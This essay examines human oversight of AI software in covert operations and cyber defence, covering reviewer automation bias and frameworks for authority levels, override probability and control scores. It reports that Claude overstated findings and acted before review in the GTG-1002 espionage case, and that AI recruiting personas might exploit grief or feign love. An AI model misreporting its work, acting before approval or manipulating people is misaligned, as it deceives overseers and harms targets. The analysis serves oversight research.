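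Twice as many people now receive a false accusation, but the log looks almost the same. If she never refuses a good selection, she approved 988 of the 1,000 when alert and 996 when tired. A manager who saw only these totals could easily think the software had improved.

To find out how well she catches bad selections, the manager has to know which ones were bad, for example by planting some, as Anthropic did. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly recommends measuring what supervisors detect, how well they intervene and how much time it takes.

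A stricter reviewer also blocks some good selections. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people using the best display refused 14% of the harmless requests. At that rate, the harbour campaign's reviewer would block about 139 good selections to stop a dozen or so bad ones, and her employer might well ask her to be less strict.

Two reviewers who see the same display and trust the same software are likely to miss the same bad selections, and each may count on the other to look. Skitka's pairs did no better than people working alone. If a second reviewer independently caught 60% of the eight bad selections that the first let through, only about three would go out, but nobody should assume that full benefit without testing it.

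### What helps a reviewer

More time probably helps, though the evidence is indirect. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those rounds had both greater time pressure and pictures that hid more of the aircraft, so either could be the reason. Hossain and colleagues' participants took a median of 16 seconds with the bare prompt, 33 with the assembled evidence and 39 with the full log. Those with the full log approved more unsafe requests than those with the assembled evidence, so extra time spent searching through a log may not improve decisions.

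The case for fewer decisions is stronger but not conclusive. Anthropic's testers got worse as requests accumulated, and its users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may give more thought to a plan, or they may have more opinions about it. The four to six approvals per campaign in the GTG-1002 espionage case were more like approvals of plans than of individual requests. But fewer requests do not help if people approve nearly all of them. Yan's third group received about 11 requests each instead of 18 and still stopped fewer excessive actions than the group that approved everything separately.

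A reviewer also needs evidence that does not come from the system she is checking. In Hossain and colleagues' design, a separate recorder tracks what the agent does without relying on the agent's own description. GTG-1002's operators read summaries written by the model they were judging. The harbour campaign's reviewer has no independent source either, so she cannot verify the accusation against the nurse.

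Supervisors can still make mistakes with that evidence on the screen, as the students with perfect instruments did. According to Hossain and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that an interface helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

A reviewer must be able to refuse before the harm occurs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after doing something irreversible. The reviewer must also be able to refuse without being punished. None of these experiments tested that, because their participants risked no job or promotion by refusing, whereas a contractor's employee who blocks 139 good replies might risk both.

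Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether making professional pilots answer for their mistakes would keep them alert when using airline-style cockpit automation. Imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who themselves felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but this pattern emerged only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be the kind of people who feel accountable. The experiment gives little support to the idea that an employer can make reviewers careful by recording their names in the log.

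### Learning from mistakes nobody reports

None of these studies tested the operators of a real covert operation. Their participants were students, pilots, cadets, volunteers and paid testers, so any conclusion about covert operators is extrapolated from other settings. Kahn and colleagues describe their cadet study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but the cadets were identifying pictures of aircraft in a survey.

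Experienced operators could do better than these participants, because they may know their targets well and an intelligence service can choose careful people and train them for months. But operators could also do worse on long shifts, particularly if the software is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

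The researchers also decided before the experiments what counted as a mistake. A covert operator may not consider a false accusation a mistake, just as the operator in Bangladesh wanted the news stories to be fake.

Secrecy makes it hard to give operators feedback on past errors. Horowitz and Kahn's participants learned after each practice round whether they had been right, and those who did well in practice were generally less likely to change their answers later. An airline can investigate an unnecessary engine shutdown and show the crew what they missed. But the harbour campaign's reviewer may never find out that she was wrong to approve the accusation, because the nurse doesn't know whom to complain to.

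## Designs meant to keep a person responsible

The harbour campaign's reviewer may approve a false accusation and never learn that it was false. Several recent proposals would make operations depend less on a reviewer's attention, mostly by deciding in advance what the software may do and who will be responsible for it. Two of them, on cyber weapons and on software that recruits spies, deal directly with covert operations. The others come from cyber defence and military command, so a sponsor would have to adapt them.

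### Four levels of authority

Security teams have begun to let software respond to attacks on their organisations' networks. If the software mistakes ordinary work for an attack, it can shut down a service that thousands of people depend on. In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) borrow a remedy from the regulation of self-driving cars.

Kang and colleagues want organisations to declare the limits within which defensive software may act, much as a carmaker declares the conditions in which its car may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. The limits would cover which machines and accounts the software may touch, at what times, how sensitive the data may be, and which responses it may use. Within those limits, the software has one of four levels of authority.

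| Level | What the software may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Propose a response | Approve it before anything happens |
| Reversible action | Act, if people can undo the action within a set time | Override it if necessary, and rehearse undoing it |
| High-impact action | Act on an authorisation that people gave in advance | Review every action afterwards |
| Halt | Almost nothing | Trigger the halt through any of at least two separate channels |

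This design matches supervision to the harm a mistake could do, so that people don't have to approve either every action or none. Kang and colleagues try it out on two invented failures. In one, the software detects a server renaming files in bulk, a common sign of ransomware, and disconnects it. But staff are moving the files as planned, and the disconnection takes down a customer service. People can undo the action, but the software would not have taken it if it had had data on the move. Kang and colleagues would have the software only recommend actions whenever it lacks information about planned changes.

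In the other failure, maintenance work puts some clocks out of sync, so time-based log-in codes stop working. The software classifies the failed log-ins as an attack and locks out every user in the organisation. It had high-impact authority, but reviewing its action afterwards does not help the people it locked out. Kang and colleagues would remove this authority from the software by default and require two people to approve any such step. Their remedy suggests that later review is the weakest of the human checks.

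The scheme also relies on somebody grading each action correctly. One of Kang and colleagues' examples of a high-impact action is freezing the account that a critical program uses, yet they treat a similar freeze as reversible in the file-moving case. A covert operation would be harder to grade. For example, deleting the harbour campaign's accusation would not make the nurse's neighbours forget what they read.

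### The chance that somebody stops it

Many organisations would claim to have human oversight because somebody has a screen and a stop button. Kang and colleagues propose measuring oversight as a probability:

P(s, t) = Pr[a qualified person overrides the software within τ | s, t]

Here, s is the software's level of authority, t is the moment, and τ is the time allowed. An organisation would estimate the probability from records of how quickly staff acknowledged alerts, whether the override channel was working, and who was on call.

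Suppose there is a 0.95 chance that someone is on call, a 0.98 chance that the channel works, and a 0.60 chance that the person acts in time. If these chances are independent, the probability of an override is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.60, or about 0.56, so a mistaken action would go ahead about 44% of the time. A perfect channel would raise the probability of an override only to 0.57. Giving the person enough time to act in 90% of cases would raise it to 0.84.

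The chances may well not be independent. A large attack could overwhelm the staff and jam the channel at the same time. If failures coincide like this, the average probability of an override could be slightly higher than 0.56, though never above 0.60, but the probability during the attack would be much lower. That is a good reason to estimate the probability separately for different conditions, as the t in the definition allows.

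The records can also make the organisation look better than it is, because everyone in a drill already knows that the software is doing something wrong, and the drill tests only how fast they respond. The person supervising a real operation first has to notice the mistake. If the 0.60 comes from drills and she recognises only half of the real mistakes, the probability falls to 0.28.

Kang and colleagues use the measure to decide how much responsibility falls on the organisation that deployed the software:

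L = α × (1 if the action was outside the declared limits) + β × (1 − P) + γ × (1 if a required safeguard failed)

Policymakers would choose the weights α, β and γ. The middle term is useful because it increases the organisation's share when nobody had a realistic chance to intervene. In Elish's moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame in that situation. Investigators can use the formula to identify which records to examine, but it does not produce a sum of money or a verdict. They still have to work out which supplier, manager or network provider could have prevented the failure.

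### Control without a loop

In *The End of the Loop* (2026), Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should stop asking whether a human is "in the loop". He gives the example of uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside a piloted one. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, described the pilot as "calling plays" for them. The pilot is in the loop if the loop includes calling the play, but on it or out of it if it covers only what each aircraft then does. The manager who approved the harbour campaign's five replies could likewise claim to be in the loop by counting that approval as part of it.

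DiNapoli also objects that the phrase covers operators whether they are asleep or awake, that it makes people adapt to the machine, and that it draws attention away from designers. In August 2017, the American destroyer John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. Safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. According to a news report that DiNapoli cites, nobody who developed or deployed the system had faced any known consequences.

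DiNapoli proposes that control is meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can do this when they design and test a system, operate it, and supervise it, and less involvement at one stage requires more at another. Three of the four earlier definitions he reviews, including the Red Cross's, also require that a person be able to intervene. He drops that requirement because many states already use defensive weapons that react too fast for a person to intervene. Under his definition, Stuxnet's makers could have had meaningful control of the sabotage even if they had no way to call it off.

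The definition therefore relies heavily on testing. DiNapoli argues that extensive tests can give people real understanding of a system whose inner workings they can't explain, much as Kepler understood how the planets move decades before Newton explained why. The comparison is reasonable for a system in stable surroundings, but weaker for an AI agent in an enemy's network, because the enemy may well try to mislead the agent.

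DiNapoli admits that his standard is vague and compares it to the "reasonable person" in negligence law, which courts also apply flexibly. But the negligence standard works because judges keep hearing cases and explaining what it requires, and covert operations seldom reach court. DiNapoli writes only about military targeting, where commanders at least have an established system of inquiries.

Hepworth and colleagues, who prefer the term "meaningful human command", build on a military practice called mission command, which leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve a commander's purpose. Close control can fail in practice because an enemy can jam the link between the operator and the machine. A machine that needs permission for each step would then be useless, while one with a mission could continue.

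But mission command relies on qualities that software may lack. A table in the paper compares the principles of mission command with what machines can do, drawing partly on a 2020 analysis by Bunker. It lists "No" for mutual trust and "Yes and No" for shared understanding, the commander's intent and disciplined initiative. A lieutenant with orders to discredit paid critics would probably hesitate over a school nurse, while software using the harbour campaign's word list would continue.

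Hepworth and colleagues also describe Devitt's earlier version of the idea, which may be easier to apply to a playbook. She based "advance control directives" on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak. A directive sets out the actions an autonomous system may take in a range of situations. A directive for the harbour campaign could forbid accusing anyone who does not hold public office, and it would show who had accepted the remaining risks.

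*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay by two researchers at the US National Defense University, sets out five levels of autonomy and the human involvement each requires. At the lowest level, software makes recommendations and people must check its output. At the middle level, it carries out limited tasks and people must stop at fixed points to review them, because just watching is not enough. At the highest level, it directs itself, and people can control it only beforehand, through testing, doctrine and institutional rules.

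Annett and Giordano argue that risk rises when human engagement weakens, not simply because software has more autonomy. The fake news operation in Bangladesh partly supports this, because its software followed a simple routine and its operator chose not to look. Annett and Giordano recommend more human involvement in high-risk missions and more autonomy in urgent ones. But MonsterMind, as Snowden described it, would have been both high-risk and urgent, and their essay gives no rule for such a case.

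### A score for control

In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) measure meaningful human control over a cyber weapon by scoring the weapon from 0 to 1 on each of five questions and taking a weighted average. They apply this measure to eleven known operations attributed to states and to one hypothetical defensive system with strong safeguards.

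| Question | Weight | Stuxnet | Imaginary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the people who deploy it understand how it behaves? | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Can they predict what it will target? | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Can they override it? | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Do they have time to intervene? | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Can anyone audit it afterwards? | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Weighted total | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.91 |

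The pass mark depends on the target. Let π be the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and let R be the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. A system at the pass mark scores 1 − 1/R on override and π on everything else, so with these weights:

Pass mark = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R)

Nayak and colleagues set R at 15, which makes the pass mark 0.875 when π is 0.85 and 0.98 when the targets are certainly civilian. The eleven real operations all failed, scoring between 0.19 and 0.66. The imaginary system passed against mixed targets but not against purely civilian ones.

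The formula is more precise than its justification. It makes sense to demand better control when civilians are at risk, but no law requires the quality of an audit trail to equal the probability that a target is civilian. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the weights and the value of R themselves, and that no court has adopted them.

Stuxnet's score is also debatable. An operation scores zero for override if there is no way to abort it, and Langner found no way to disable the sabotage code on an infected controller. Changing only that score would lower the total to 0.35. An operation gets full marks for prediction if people can list its targets in advance, and Stuxnet's makers could arguably list the controllers they meant to sabotage. Changing only the prediction score would raise the total to 0.55. Stuxnet fails in both cases, so the scale is better at identifying very poor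 control than at ranking operations.

Nayak and colleagues checked the scoring by having three copies of a language model rate all twelve cases. The copies agreed closely, though copies of one model might agree even if the scale were poor. They rated every real operation lower than the researchers had, and gave the imaginary system 0.80 to 0.82, a failing score. The researchers accept that it is unclear whether any usable system would pass. Their descriptions of systems also need care, since they class the NSA's TURBINE with defensive alerting tools, whereas the leaked documents describe a system for controlling implants.

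Nayak and colleagues want to write the score into a treaty. A state would be responsible for harm done by its autonomous cyber weapon, even if no person had chosen the target, unless it could show that the weapon had a passing score and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. This would give states a reason to build better controls. But a hospital damaged by software that broke its limits might have no claim against a state whose weapon had passed, even though the hospital did nothing to cause the failure. The hospital would also have to find out which state was responsible, a problem that Nayak and colleagues leave to others.

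### AI personas that recruit spies

In 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American nonprofit, proposed safeguards for software that helps intelligence officers recruit informants. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* includes a story set in 2028, in which a program identifies a foreign government researcher who seems unhappy at work. An officer lets the program contact him under a false identity on a technical message board. The program exchanges messages with him for about a week before the officer takes over.

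SCSP wants a human officer to make the final choice of target, decide whether to recruit that person, and approve any dangerous task the recruit receives. A named "Responsible Officer", such as the head of the local CIA station, would answer for each operation. A second officer would check it for counterintelligence risks, such as a trap by the other side. The system would log every message, ideally with a short reason for sending it. Technical experts would carry out classified audits, and an oversight officer inside each agency could make surprise inspections.

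These safeguards directly address operations in which everyone can blame someone else. They do less to control what happens between approvals. SCSP itself warns that an AI persona might exploit a bereavement or pretend to be in love. If it does so during that first week, the officer may read about it only when deciding whether to recruit the researcher. She can still refuse, but he will already have confided in a foreign intelligence service, and his own government may hold that against him even if he is never recruited.

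SCSP expects one officer to oversee dozens of these conversations. Suppose she has 40, with 15 outgoing messages a day in each. Reading all 600 messages at 30 seconds each would take five hours. She could do that, but it would leave her little time for the personal work with informants that SCSP wants to free her for. With 300 conversations, reading every message would take more than 37 hours a day.

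The logged reasons would help the second officer look for problems, but they come from the software she is checking. A log entry such as "I reassured him about payment because he seemed worried about money" may sound plausible when something else led the model to do so. The officer's job is to protect the agency, so she would not necessarily protect the researcher.

### What the designs share

The proposals address different subjects but overlap a good deal. The table combines their most useful parts into one set of safeguards for a scripted covert operation.

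| Safeguard | Source of the idea | Failure it addresses | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person signs for each playbook | SCSP | Everyone involved blames someone else | The person signs without understanding it |
| Limits on targets and duration | Kang and colleagues; Devitt | The software reaches people nobody meant to affect, or runs on after its purpose has gone | The software misidentifies a target |
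| Approval for irreversible steps | Annett and Giordano; SCSP | Harm that nobody can undo | The reviewer is hurried or sees too little |
| Logs that nobody can alter | Kang and colleagues | Investigators cannot tell what happened | Nobody reads them |
| Inspection by cleared outsiders | Nayak and colleagues; SCSP | The sponsor investigates itself | The sponsor hides the operation from them |

SCSP attaches a person's name to each operation. Requiring a signature for each version of the playbook would be stricter, because an engineer who replaced a word list with a language model would need a new one. The person who signs should also have seen the test results, or the signature will not satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition.

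Kang and colleagues propose the most extensive logging. They would send a copy of every alert, command and override, along with the software's version, through a one-way channel to a store that the software cannot rewrite. This is practical on a network the organisation owns, but an agent hiding in an enemy's network cannot send such a stream without risking discovery. The same conflict between keeping records and staying hidden recurs throughout ECHOTRIBBLE.

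Outside inspectors need security clearance to see the records, and they must be independent to be useful. Inspectors from the same agency have the clearance but may depend on the agency for promotion. SCSP suggests the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US government body, as one possible auditor. Congress could add legal duties of the kind Deeks recommends. A contractor working secretly for a foreign ministry would probably have no such inspectors.

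### The argument from speed

Commanders may object that all this takes time. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that software can cut the time spent gathering and sorting information to almost nothing, but a person still needs time to decide. If a rival lets its software decide, the side that waits for a person may lose, however good that person's judgement is.

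The piece cites an industry tracker of how quickly attackers exploit newly published software flaws. The average time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. If attackers can exploit a flaw within hours, a defender who waits until Monday for approval to repair it is at serious risk of being attacked first.

A poor review can be worse than none, because it adds delay without protection. The piece gives the example of Microsoft, which used engineers in China to maintain American government computer systems. To satisfy Pentagon rules, it hired people in the United States to enter the engineers' changes. These "digital escorts" often didn't understand the changes, so in practice they approved whatever they received.

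The best reply is to require approval only for choices that are rare, grave or irreversible. Suppose an intrusion lasts four days and involves 1,000 actions. Approving them all at a minute each would take almost 17 hours. If only five need approval and each takes 20 minutes, the reviews add an hour and 40 minutes, less than 2% of the four days. Somebody has to be on call at night, or a 20-minute decision could wait until morning. The Cipher Brief piece accepts much of this reply, since it also calls for different rules for reversible and irreversible actions.

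A grave choice can also be urgent, and a country that waits before striking back may suffer damage that an automatic strike would have prevented. DiNapoli answers that every restraint in war has disadvantages, including the ban on chemical weapons, and that if competition alone justified dropping a restraint, all of them would be abolished. He also argues that a person can control a machine without matching its abilities, just as a conductor doesn't have to play every instrument.

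The argument that human approval is too slow is strongest for defenders, who cannot choose when an attack comes. Most sponsors of covert operations set their own timing and can wait for approval. Stuxnet waited 27 days between attacks on the rotors, and the people behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign mostly worked office hours. A reply about the harbour lease would be just as persuasive a few hours later. Intruders may have to hurry once defenders notice them, but that doesn't justify removing approval from the days before.

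### The harbour campaign with safeguards

With all five safeguards in place, the official has to read the engineer's test results and then sign the playbook. He learns from the results that the software sometimes accuses people who have taken no money. If he wants to accuse only paid critics, he will probably strike out the accusation or restrict it to a list of people with documented payments.

If separate software enforces the list, the program cannot select the accusation for the nurse, because her name isn't on it. This protects her better than approval, which fails whenever the reviewer misses something. Approval still matters for people on the list, because a payment from the rival bidder may have an innocent explanation.

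An end date would stop the accounts when the lease decision is made, even if the contractor forgets about them. The log would show which rule selected each reply and who approved it. If a name were listed by mistake, inspectors could trace it to the person who added it.

These safeguards prevent the mistakes that the official would recognise as mistakes, but they don't make the campaign honest. The nurse might still receive a friendly joke from a neighbour who doesn't exist. If the official is happy to smear anyone who objects to the lease, he will sign the original playbook and approve the accusation against the nurse. The operator in Bangladesh would presumably have signed for every false story. In such a case, only an inspector with the power to stop the operation could help, and only if he believed its purpose was wrong, or at least unlawful.

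### An espionage campaign with safeguards

In one of the GTG-1002 examples, Claude created a hidden account and downloaded data before the operator's review. Requiring approval for irreversible steps would make the operator decide before the download. People can delete a hidden account if they have a record of it, but they can't make stolen information secret again.

A separate log would help with Claude's habit of overstating what it had found. The operator could check Claude's claim that a password worked against a record of the attempt. Another team taking over the stolen access would no longer have to rely on Claude's own notes. The operator would still have to open a document that Claude had called worthless to find out whether it was important.

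Limits would do less here than in the harbour campaign. Suppose the operator forbids any action on industrial equipment, and Claude mistakes the computer monitoring a chemical tank for an unused test machine. If Claude applies the rule itself, the rule would not protect the tank. A list of permitted machines, enforced by separate software, would keep Claude away from that computer. But to write the list, the operator would have to know what is on the network before entering it, and the intrusion is partly meant to find that out. He could reasonably let Claude survey the network first and have it ask him before it changes anything.

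A signature on the playbook would show who chose the target and accepted Claude's known faults. It would not have prevented the theft, which was the purpose of the campaign. Inspectors from the sponsoring state might object to disabling a tank alarm, because that could expose the operation or kill people, but they would be much less likely to object to the victims' loss of privacy.

### What researchers have tested

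Researchers have tested some of the parts, but none of the complete designs comes with results from a real covert operation. Kang and colleagues worked through their two failures on paper, and the passes and fails they report are illustrations. They say an organisation would need to set the thresholds and weights using its own drills and trial runs. Nayak and colleagues tested whether copies of a model would score operations consistently, but not whether a high score reduces harm.

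DiNapoli makes a legal argument and supports it with testing rules that the Pentagon already applies to weapons. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their concept with a fictional scenario, and Annett and Giordano report no test of their own concept. SCSP developed its safeguards in workshops with intelligence and AI specialists. It recommends running small pilot projects and having outside experts attack the system every six months to find weaknesses.

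The approval step has the most experimental evidence, but the results are mixed. Reviewers stopped most of the harmful actions in some studies and very few in others. Pilots did not become significantly more careful when researchers made them accountable for their mistakes, so a signature may establish who is responsible without improving anyone's judgement.

An agency could test much of the rest without running a covert operation. It could put false targets on a practice network to see whether the limits hold, cut one of the halt channels without warning, and ask inspectors to reconstruct a failure from the log alone. It could also measure how often its staff stop a planted mistake in time, and use that figure instead of the 0.60 in the illustration.
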